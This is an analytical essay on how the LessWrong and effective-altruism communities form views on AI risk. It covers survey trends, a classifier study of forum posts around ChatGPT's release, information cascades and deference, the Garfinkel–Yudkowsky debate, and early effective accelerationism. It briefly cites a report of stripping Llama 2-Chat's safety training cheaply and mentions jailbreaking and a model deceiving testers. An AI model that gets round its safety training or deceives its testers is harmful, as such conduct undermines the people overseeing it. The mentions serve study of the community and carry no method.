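In 2011 one member tried to find out whether regulars thought differently from casual readers. The member measured attachment to the site by combining how much of the Sequences people had read, how long they had been around, and how much karma (points from other readers' votes) they had. The analysis, posted in the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, covered 822 respondents. Those more attached to the site were more likely to name unfriendly AI, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought a great disaster more likely.

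The Sequences may have persuaded people, but those who already found the argument convincing also had more reason to read hundreds of essays about it, and those who found it tiresome had more reason to leave. The 2013 survey's analysts found no notable correlation between time in the community and any of the probabilities people gave, and suggested that time on the site did not change people's views. They tested only numerical answers, so regulars may still have been more likely to choose AI from the list of disasters.

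An experiment on Slate Star Codex, a blog that shared many readers with LessWrong, measured persuasion more directly. Its author gave readers essays about AI risk and asked how concerned they were on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of them also answered the question beforehand. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, average concern rose by half a point. Seventy percent said they had finished their essays. Only about 10% were fairly sure who had written them, so the writers' reputations probably don't explain the effect. The change was small, but the blog's readers had probably met the argument before, and the essays might have had more effect on people who hadn't.

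### Earlier dates and a changing membership

The largest change in the surveys was in when respondents expected the Singularity. The median guess moved from 2090 in the 2014 survey, 76 years away, to 2040 in the 2024 survey, 16 years away. Three-quarters of those who gave a date in 2014 chose 2060 or later, whereas three-quarters in 2024 chose 2060 or earlier. The surveys let respondents decide what "Singularity" meant, and the 2016 organiser recommended adding a definition, but vague wording alone is unlikely to explain a shift of fifty years.

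It's harder to tell whether individuals changed their minds. Only about a quarter of the 2024 respondents had been in the community for ten years or more, so most of them could not have taken the 2014 survey. The share working in or studying AI also rose, from 2.8% in 2014 to 15.6% in 2023 and 15.4% in 2024. The change in who answered could alone have moved the median this far, if newcomers expected much earlier dates. Some long-time members probably changed their estimates, given how much AI improved between 2014 and 2024, but we can't tell from these figures.

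The 2024 survey asked for an ID key, so the organiser could compare some people's answers across years. Just over half of that year's respondents had taken an earlier survey.

The rise in the estimated chance of disaster, from 20% to 30%, is smaller and harder to interpret. The question covers every kind of disaster, including pandemics and nuclear war, which people may also have come to fear more. Even if AI accounts for the whole rise, people may have come to expect superintelligence sooner without thinking it more dangerous. For example, someone might always have believed that superintelligence, once built, has a 30% chance of killing nearly everyone. If they think there is an even chance of it being built by 2100, AI adds 15 percentage points to their estimate. If they later become certain that it will be built by then, AI adds 30.

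A more recent survey, available on the EA Forum in 2026, asked about a wider range of outcomes. Its 59 respondents gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, was 2033. The group was small and wasn't a sample of LessWrong readers, so the 25% figure can't be added to the earlier series.

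### Abstract and tangible risk

Harket and colleagues (2025) studied LessWrong posts rather than survey answers. They collected posts with the site's tags for AI risk and alignment from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023. They found 901 posts by 454 authors and analyzed 884 of the posts. OpenAI released ChatGPT halfway through this period, on 30 November 2022.

The researchers first used software to sort the posts and comments into 108 groups with similar vocabulary, then chose two groups whose activity seemed to change around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They read 20 highly upvoted posts and comments from these groups, then studied six more posts closely. From this reading, they distinguished two ways of writing about AI risk.

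Posts about *abstract* risk discuss future systems and what they might do of their own accord, as in the paperclip example. The researchers' model case is a post whose author imagines picking at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, and argues that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. The danger in this scenario comes from how much a plan must change the world to reach such a goal, not from anyone's bad intentions.

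Posts about *tangible* risk discuss existing systems and what people might do with them. A clear example is a report that someone with one graphics processor and less than $200 could remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a language model anyone could download. Afterward, the model was still useful but no longer refused harmful requests. The report's argument rests on an experiment that others can repeat.

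The distinction is useful, but it combines several differences. Abstract posts speculate about how AI itself might behave in the future, while tangible posts use evidence to discuss how people misuse AI now. A post can easily mix the two. For example, a post might report an experiment in which a current model deceived its testers. That post is empirical and about the present, but the danger it describes comes from the AI rather than from a person misusing it. Harket and colleagues' coders struggled with such mixed posts, and the team concluded that posts lie on a spectrum.

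### How the classifier works

Three people could not read 884 long posts carefully enough, so the team built a program to sort them. Team members wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk. An abstract example is about nanobots taking apart all matter on Earth to make paperclips, and a tangible one is about jailbreaking ChatGPT (getting around its safeguards).

A small language model then turned every sentence and every post into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program could now calculate how similar a post was to each example sentence. It cut long posts into pieces and averaged the results. Then it gave each post a score for each kind of risk:

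score = 0.7 × (similarity to the closest example) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32 examples)

Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.50 to the closest tangible example and an average similarity of 0.20 to all the tangible examples. Its tangible score is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41. If the figures for the abstract examples are 0.40 and 0.25, its abstract score is 0.355. The program labels the post tangible because 0.41 is higher. The researchers also subtracted the abstract score from the tangible score to get the post's "tangible lean", which is +0.055 here.

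They called the winning score, here 0.41, the program's confidence. The name is misleading because the score measures how close a post is to the winning examples, not how far that score exceeds the others. A post that scores 0.41 and 0.40 is nearly a tie, but it gets the same confidence as one that scores 0.41 and 0.10.

To test the program, three members of the team each labelled the same 40 posts, then agreed on the answers. The program matched 34 of these answers (85%). Before discussion, any two of the team members had agreed about 80% of the time. The program's score is respectable for such a simple method, but with only 40 posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The team also found that half of the program's six errors had confidence below 0.25. This helped persuade them that low confidence flags ambiguous posts, though the finding rests on only three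 posts.

### After ChatGPT

The program labelled 28.5% of posts tangible in the year before ChatGPT and 39.5% in the year after. It still labelled the majority abstract.

The researchers put more trust in a second analysis, in which they dropped posts with confidence below 0.35 and compared the average lean of the remaining 55% before and after the release. They report a difference of d = 0.41, where d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average post after the release was more tangible than about two-thirds of the posts before it. The researchers call this a medium-to-large effect, but by the usual convention it falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

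Some of this shift may come from the study's method. Its two categories were built from groups of posts chosen because activity in them seemed to change around the releases. Testing for a change in the categories on those same posts makes a positive result more likely. The tangible examples also include one about jailbreaking ChatGPT. Nobody could mention ChatGPT by name before it existed, so a later post that mentions it in passing may move towards the tangible examples even if its argument is as abstract as those from 2021. The formula makes this worse by giving 70% of the weight to the closest example. Running the program again with all product names removed would show how much of the shift comes from vocabulary.

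The effect for GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was weaker (d = 0.29), and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only posts with a confidence of at least 0.45. They see it as a continuation of the trend, but there may have been no separate GPT-4 effect. If ChatGPT raised the tangible share from 28.5% to 39.5% at once, GPT-4 changed nothing, and people posted at a steady rate, the share before GPT-4 would average about 31%. This assumes that the "before" group includes every earlier post in the collection, covering twelve months at 28.5% and three and a half months at 39.5%. The share after GPT-4 would then be 8.5 points higher than the average before it, a difference roughly three-quarters as large as ChatGPT's. The reported effect for GPT-4 is also roughly three-quarters of the effect for ChatGPT.

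In a graph of monthly averages, the tangible lean rises shortly before ChatGPT came out. The researchers attribute this to the monthly averaging, which is plausible because ChatGPT was released on the last day of a month. Weekly figures would show whether they are right.

The study's most serious gap is the lack of a comparison forum. After November 2022, people all over the internet began writing about ChatGPT. If posts about AI on Reddit or a general technology forum became more tangible by the same amount, LessWrong's shift would mostly reflect the news rather than anything particular to LessWrong. If the other forums had already been discussing misuse, or shifted much further, LessWrong's readers would look unusually attached to their old subjects. Harket and colleagues need such a comparison to support their description of the shift as a pragmatic adjustment by this particular community.

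### Did the community split?

A forum's subject can change because its members take up new topics or because a new faction arrives with different ones. Harket and colleagues conclude that LessWrong did not divide into camps, based on the share of authors who wrote at least one abstract and one tangible post. This share was 94% when they counted posts at low levels of confidence, but 2.3% when they counted only the posts with the highest confidence. They take the high figure as proof of a shared discussion, and the low one as a sign that only a few authors write purely one kind of post.

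The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. It would mean that about 427 of the 454 authors wrote at least one tangible post. But even if every post had come from the year after ChatGPT, when 39.5% were tangible, the collection would contain only about 349 tangible posts, written by at most 349 people. The figure must therefore use some other definition. It may leave out people who wrote only once or twice. Or a post may count as both abstract and tangible when both of its scores pass the threshold. If that threshold is low, nearly every author would count as having written both kinds, whatever they wrote about.

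The fall to 2.3% isn't good evidence of a split either, because raising the threshold leaves fewer posts per author, and an author with only one post left can't appear in both categories. If a forum had no camps and every post had a 35% chance of being tangible, whoever wrote it, an author with five posts would have an 88% chance of having written both kinds. An author with two posts would have about a 46% chance. The 884 posts come to about two per author before the researchers remove any, so a strict threshold would push the overlap towards zero even in a united community.

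A better test would compare the real overlap with the overlap after randomly shuffling the labels among the posts. If authors specialise, the real overlap will be clearly lower. Following the people who wrote both before and after ChatGPT's release would be even more informative. If their posts became more tangible, members changed their subject, but if their posts stayed the same and new authors wrote most of the tangible ones, the change came from recruitment.

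The program would also miss a split between members who fear superintelligence and members who welcome it, since both groups write about the same subject.

### A change of subject is not a change of belief

The program's labels, like the keyword tags on the Extropians archive, record a post's topic, not its author's opinion. A post dismissing the paperclip example as nonsense resembles the abstract examples nearly as much as a post arguing that it will come true. If half of LessWrong's authors had stopped believing in the danger and written long essays explaining why, the abstract share might have risen.

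People may have written more about superintelligence even as its share of posts fell. If a forum grows from 300 posts a year to 600 while the share that are abstract falls from 71.5% to 60.5%, the number of abstract posts rises from about 215 to 363.

People can also write about tangible risks for opposite reasons. Someone may study the Llama experiment because they think superintelligence is a fantasy and criminals are the only danger worth worrying about. Another person, with a very high P(doom), may study it because they think developers who cannot keep a chatbot's safety training in place are unlikely to control something smarter than themselves.

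LessWrong posts, like the mailing-list archives, don't show the views of people who only read. A third of respondents to the 2024 survey had never written a post or comment on LessWrong. The survey's organiser, one of the community's most active members, admitted to ignoring most of the posts about AI.

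## Whose judgement do members rely on?

Few people who follow AI have time to check every argument about it, so they often defer to others, meaning they adopt a belief because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons. Deference can be sensible, as when people take a doctor's advice, and someone who has read about AI for a weekend would be unwise to ignore those who have studied it for years.

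Deference works well in medicine partly because doctors find out whether their patients recover. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the arrival of AGI gets one result, possibly decades later, so it is hard to know who is good at it. The experts are also self-selected. People who spend years on AI risk mostly do so because they already found the danger plausible, while those who thought it silly worked on something else. The specialists' average opinion could therefore be too gloomy even if they are all honest and careful.

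Members of these forums try to distinguish what they believe from their own reasoning, which they call an independent impression, from what they believe after adjusting for others' opinions. Someone's argument can change a member's independent impression if it is persuasive, but deferring to a person who seems clever doesn't count. People who report a number without saying which kind of belief it reflects can mislead others. Suppose a woman's own reasoning gives a P(doom) of 10%, but she moves to 30% out of respect for a friend. If she tells the friend "30%", the friend may take this as confirmation of their own estimate.

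### How sensible people copy a mistake

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how a whole group can end up wrong even though everyone in it reasons well. In what they called an information cascade, people copy others' earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

In a simple version, people announce, one after another, whether they think a claim is true, when it is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the clues behind them, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own clue.

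The first person follows their clue. If the second person's clue agrees, they give the same answer. The third person can then work out that two clues point the same way. Even if their own clue disagrees, it is outnumbered, so they repeat the answer. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's answer, because the third would have given it whatever their clue was. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also repeats the answer, as does everyone afterwards.

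If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The outcome thus depends on the first pair to agree. For any pair, the chances are:

- both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- one of each: 0.42

The chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 15.5%. A cascade has an 82% chance of having begun by the time four people have spoken.

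A 2022 survey on deference had 91 respondents. A group of that size would be wrong about three times in 100,000 if everyone wrote down their clues in secret and the group went with the majority, but nearly one time in six if they spoke in turn. Speaking in turn would make the group about as reliable as a secret vote among five people, and adding another thousand speakers wouldn't improve it.

Real forums do better than this because members can give their reasons as well as their answers. Cascades are also fragile. A newcomer whose clue is right 95% of the time should trust it over the two weaker clues that started the cascade, and if the newcomer explains what they know, others can change their answers too. The model fits best where people share conclusions without reasons, such as a date for AGI or a P(doom) in a social media profile.

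### Counting one opinion many times

Members had noticed this danger themselves. A forum post of October 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, warned that people were treating each other's dates as independent when all their information might come from the same ten or so people. Hearing the same view repeatedly would then make them too confident. Groups of friends might also settle on similar dates for no good reason.

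One commenter on the post mentioned a rule for learning from other people's probabilities by multiplying your own odds by theirs. Someone who thinks a claim 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) and meets an expert who thinks it 80% likely (4 to 1) ends up at even odds, or 50%. If two more people then say 80%, the rule gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. That is correct if all three had separate evidence, but if the other two got their 80% from the expert, they added no evidence and the listener should have stayed at 50%.

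Usually people's opinions overlap without being exact copies. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same mistake. When people average n equally good estimates, the average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 91 people with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 91 / (1 + 90 × 0.3) = 91 / 28 = 3.25. Suppose each of them would typically miss the date of AGI by ten years. If their errors were independent, the average would typically miss by about one year. With the correlation, it misses by about five and a half. Even a million people would be worth no more than 3.33.

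The 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual correlation. At 0.1, the 91 people would count as about nine. But members' views are bound to be somewhat correlated even if nobody copies anyone else, because members read the same reports and follow the same news.

Another commenter on the post gave an example from around 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. Some of those people had heard it from one another and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. A long chain of deference can therefore pass on a true belief, but the commenter could not have known it was true by counting the people who held it.

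Members can also copy their own group by rejecting outsiders. A third commenter called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that today's methods can lead to AGI. If nobody in the group takes Marcus seriously, members might respond to his doubts by expecting AGI even sooner, without examining his reasons any more carefully than a loyal follower would.

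### Whom members named in 2022

The October 2022 post also invited readers to rank, in a short survey, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents were users of the EA Forum and LessWrong.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a great deal of AI safety work. Her "bio anchors" approach used the human brain and other biological quantities as reference points to estimate when developers would be able to afford the computing power for an AI that transforms the economy. The next four people, with similar totals, were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each got at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below these four. The organisers also tried giving three points for a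 first place, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the general picture. Few respondents relied on the forecasting site Metaculus or on surveys of AI researchers.

Respondents volunteered through a post about deference, so the sample probably included many people who had already thought about whom they trusted. The survey also didn't record how much respondents relied on the people they named. Its results therefore can't distinguish someone who copied Cotra's date from someone who moved their own estimate a year or two towards it.

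The large number who named themselves is hard to take at face value. These communities respect people who have worked out their own view, and even an anonymous respondent may not like to admit to having none. One respondent later wrote that they might well have claimed an "inside view" (another name for an independent impression) when they really had confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from those around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them indirectly, even though they didn't think much of the forecasting methods.

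The line between relying on one's own judgement and relying on someone else's is blurry, even for a person trying to be accurate. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that members say, for example, that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030. A member who said this could sincerely name either themselves or Cotra as the source of the estimate, since the numbers are their own and the model is hers.

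The results could look more varied than they are if some of the people named, including respondents who named themselves, took their views from someone else. Suppose that four of ten respondents name Cotra, three name themselves, and three each name a different colleague, which makes seven sources. If two of the colleagues took their dates from Cotra and one of the people who named themselves used her model, then seven of the ten dates come from Cotra and there are only four sources. The organisers suspected something like this was happening, and they grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together in one chart because the three relied on similar assumptions and arguments. A follow-up survey could measure the effect by asking the people named whom they rely on, then asking those people the same question, until the same names recur.

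### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

A few months before the survey, forum members had argued about Yudkowsky, one of the people on its list. In April 2022 he published an essay suggesting that humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". That June, Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight.

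Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance, had already gone through the arguments themselves in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called extremely high. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but objected to treating Yudkowsky's *estimate* as worth more than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

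He believed that readers were deferring to Yudkowsky, because the essay caused such a stir with hardly any new argument. He couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect under another author's name. This is reasonable evidence, but some readers may have been upset by the essay's tone, or worried about Yudkowsky himself, without raising their own P(doom).

Most of the post is about past forecasts, two of which Garfinkel considered plain failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 his institute expected to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel found the nanotechnology forecast especially telling because it resembles Yudkowsky's present view about AI. Both times, Yudkowsky was far more certain than most people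 that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Garfinkel gave three further examples that are matters of judgement. In the 2008 takeoff debate, Yudkowsky expected that a small team could succeed with little computing power. AI companies have since needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had thought more important than Yudkowsky did. Garfinkel also thought the arguments for AI risk in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers holding. He thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on "coherence arguments", which start from mathematical results about consistent choices and conclude that a capable AI will pursue some goal single-mindedly. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

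### The replies about selective examples

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disliked Garfinkel's post and answered it point by point. He noted that Yudkowsky was barely 20 in 1999 and had long since disowned everything he wrote in those years, and that the 2001 forecast was presented as "only a guess" that depended on funding. Habryka agreed with Yudkowsky about most of the later examples, and thought Garfinkel was presenting open disagreements as mistakes. He was confident that he could write a more damaging post of the same kind about any other leading figure in effective altruism.

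Garfinkel had said openly that he picked the examples because they were bad, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Suppose a forecaster has made 60 bold predictions. A critic looking for failures could list the same six whether only those six had failed, which would be an excellent record, or 54 had. To judge Yudkowsky's record, someone would have to collect all of his predictions, good and bad, and do the same for the people he is being compared with.

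Garfinkel's answer about Yudkowsky's age was that plenty of 20-year-olds hold strange opinions, but very few conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and spend years on the work. The early forecasts seem to me to deserve some weight because Yudkowsky acted on them, though less than a recent forecast would.

The two sides also disagreed about what disowning a forecast achieves. One commenter said that it doesn't remove the failure from the record. Habryka replied that someone who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel agreed that this mattered, but he couldn't find anywhere that Yudkowsky explained what his failed nanotechnology forecast had taught him about forecasting AI. Habryka pointed to a passage in which Yudkowsky makes fun of the dates he gave in 1999. Yudkowsky accepts there that the dates were wrong,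 but he mostly warns readers not to use his errors as a young man against other people's forecasts.

Habryka cited Christiano as someone who thought Hanson's side of the 2008 debate had aged badly. Christiano explained that he had meant Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive. He thought events had favoured Hanson on whether progress would be gradual and spread across many groups. Habryka then amended his comment.

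Garfinkel conceded in a long follow-up that the post's main conclusion had too little support, because he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his obvious strengths. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel also said that he should have explained how he found his examples, and that he might drop the one about coherence arguments. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

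### Can people defer to someone they think is overconfident?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought people should defer to him more than to almost anyone else. Ngo believed that pioneering a new field is so difficult that anyone who tries will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often just avoided making large claims. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that copying exact probabilities mattered much less.

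Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism movement had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list. It would be good evidence if members had moved because they checked his arguments, but if many moved because they trusted him, counting them in his favour counts his own opinion again.

A similar problem came up with Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. One commenter thought critics were forgetting Soares, and said that he was just as capable as Yudkowsky, had entered the field much later, and had arrived at about the same P(doom). Another replied that the institute was unlikely to have chosen a director who disagreed. Soares may well have reached his view independently, but his job as director adds little evidence that he did.

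Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that exact probabilities matter a great deal to funders. For example, a funder who wants to prevent human extinction might consider work on pandemics. Stopping a deadly pandemic saves humanity in the long run only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, the work keeps half its value. If it is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work keeps one ten-thousandth. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, because the higher one applied only if nothing unexpectedly good happened. Even at 95%, pandemic work would be worth only a tenth of what it is worth at 50%.

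Ngo answered that people shouldn't adopt one of a person's estimates and ignore the rest of that person's outlook. Yudkowsky may think AI is far more important than pandemics, but he also seems to think that most money spent on AI safety achieves very little. A funder who adopts only the first belief might move the whole pandemic budget to projects that Yudkowsky considers useless. Ngo would rather give each outlook a share of the available resources and follow it on the questions most important to that outlook.

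To show that the size of this share isn't critical, Ngo worked through an example. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research, and Ngo gives them 10%. A cautious person might halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then give the result 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure the other 70%:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice Ngo's own 10%, and Ngo thought a twofold difference would rarely change whether to fund something so uncertain. Shah replied that raising an outlook's share of a budget from 10% to 20% doubles its funding. I think Shah is right about funders, who must divide a fixed sum. Ngo's advice makes more sense for researchers looking for promising ideas, as Shah acknowledged.

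Garfinkel notes in the post that Yudkowsky has not asked anyone to defer to him, and one commenter added that Yudkowsky considers such deference useless. In Yudkowsky's view, humanity needs people who would have noticed the dangers without his help, and someone who only repeats his conclusions can't discover what he has missed.

### Prestige and karma

In a 2001 paper, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an explanation for why people defer to those with prestige. Beginners gain a lot by learning from the most skilled person around, but they can't easily judge skill, so they listen to whoever others respect. This saves time, but it also means that respect attracts more respect, much as early answers get copied in a cascade. One newcomer to effective altruism commented on Garfinkel's post that they had been puzzled by how little pushback there was against confident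 predictions of doom, and had put it down to reverence for the founder of the field.

Prestige can also carry over from one subject to another. Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong include a series on quantum mechanics, and a physicist in the same discussion said that finding those essays correct had raised his respect for Yudkowsky "quite a bit". Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was far too certain in them about a disputed interpretation of the theory, and trusted his AI forecasts less as a result. Both commenters used the essays to help them judge claims they couldn't check directly. That is sensible to try, but explaining an established theory well takes a different skill from predicting a technology that doesn't exist yet.

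LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members with more karma, its measure of standing, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote that counts for more than an ordinary one. Suppose a veteran's strong vote is worth eight points and a newcomer's ordinary vote is worth one. If five veterans strongly upvote a post and 30 newcomers downvote it, its score is 40 − 30 = +10, although six in seven voters were against it.

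There is a good case for giving more weight to votes from members with more karma. People who have written things that others found useful are probably better than average at recognising useful writing, and the weighting stops a crowd that arrives from a news story from taking over the site. The risk is a feedback loop in which members who share the prevailing outlook gain karma, their votes lift posts that share it, and the people who wrote those posts gain karma as well. On comments, readers can vote separately on whether they agree, which should help them reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

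Votes may also influence later votes. In a 2013 experiment on a news discussion site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments a single upvote. Those comments finished with scores about 25% higher on average than comments left alone. When the researchers gave an early downvote instead, other users tended to correct it. If LessWrong readers behave similarly, an early strong upvote from a veteran could raise a comment's final score by more than the vote's own points. However, the experiment didn't test weighted votes or discussions of AI risk.

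In 2023, "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" scored 47 points on the EA Forum and −32 on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. LessWrong readers don't reject all criticism of him, since "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" earned 110 points there the same year. Perhaps they dislike attacks on a person but welcome disagreement on a subject, or perhaps the second essay was simply better. Both sites use weighted voting, so that alone can't explain why the first essay did well on one and badly on the other. LessWrong's operators could measure the effect of weighting by recounting old votes at one point each and checking which posts would have risen or fallen.

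Readers can also easily mistake a post's high score for a sign that its conclusion is true, when the votes are about whether the post was worth reading. One commenter on Garfinkel's post complained that many members form their views by averaging other people's conclusions according to "seniority, karma, vibes, etc.", without working out where the arguments differ.

### A change of mind with reasons attached

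Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which many well-known AI researchers have appeared, so his opinions reach a large part of these communities. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks that by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

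Before giving the new dates, Patel presented evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end. The OpenAI figures measure AI use rather than any increase in discoveries, so METR's finding supports his case best.

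Progress in mathematics moved Patel most. In 2023, he recalls, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as solved problems, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that produces a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. A system that keeps trying ideas and borrows from neighbouring fields could therefore achieve a great deal without deep new theory.

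Because Patel sets out these steps, a reader can dispute a particular one. The weakest is probably the comparison. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model takes a lot of money and computing power. More had raised a similar objection in 1998. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could become superb at suggesting ideas and still have to wait for the results.

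People who are given reasons may still defer to the person giving them. A commenter on the 2022 timelines post observed that people who hear technical reasons for a date may think they are judging the reasons when they are in fact trusting the speaker. The speaker has also chosen which reasons to mention. Patel partly addressed this problem on 24 November, when he answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He began with an objection from a reader who uses AI at work every day, had seen nothing like what the essay described, and wondered whether Patel had a real job. Patel said it was debatable whether he did, and added that he had himself argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they can't learn as people do.

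His own change of mind wasn't independent of the forums' favourite forecasters either. He had been debating the question with people for months, and in the essay he thanks Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, for working with him on much of the text. Three days after the essay came out, Patel published *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview in which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Kokotajlo gives an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

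Patel, Christiano and Kokotajlo talk to one another or to the same people, and they probably rely on many of the same figures from the same few companies. A regular listener could easily miss this and count them as three independent sources. Kokotajlo's opponent in the debate, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, puts the chance of the same event at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

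## How did accelerationists become an opposing camp?

The people who argued over Yudkowsky's forecasts mostly agreed that AI risk was a serious subject, even when they put the danger at a few percent. In May 2022 a group on Twitter started a movement for people who thought fear of AI was the bigger problem. A user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos, after Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, traces the movement to late-night Twitter voice chats early in the Covid pandemic. Many participants worked for large technology companies, found them unambitious, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Jezos later said that these companies made engineers feel like bad people, and that he had wanted an ideology in which engineers were the heroes.

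Jezos admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and several users asked in response what e/acc was. The movement did not yet have a programme, but it already had an opponent, because its name was a jab at effective altruism.

### The argument from physics and markets

The fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which appeared on Jezos's Substack in July 2022. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of it. The *Notes* extend this idea to everything. They argue that physics favours life because life is good at capturing energy and copying itself, and favours intelligence because it helps life find resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence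 because it moves resources to whichever of these organisms prove useful.

The case against central control rests partly on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. In a simple form, it says that

rise in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness / average fitness

Suppose half of a town's companies grow by 30% a year and the other half, equally large at the start, shrink by 10%. The average growth factor is 1.1 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. After a year the growing companies make up more of the economy, so the average factor rises by 0.04 / 1.1, or about 0.036. If every company grew by 10%, the average would stay at 1.1. Accelerationists conclude that regulators who make companies more alike also stop them from improving. They add that regulators work from crude models and poor information, and that a corrupt or mistaken official at the top can do damage at every level below.

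Several of these premises are factual, and one can be true while another is false. England's idea concerns how lifelike structures might arise, and it would take much more argument to get from that to a law that favours stock markets. Fisher's theorem is sound, but "fitness" in it means only growth, so the arithmetic would be the same whether the growing companies in the example sold vaccines or fentanyl. There is much more evidence that markets adapt better than planners, though most of it comes from markets in which people make the decisions.

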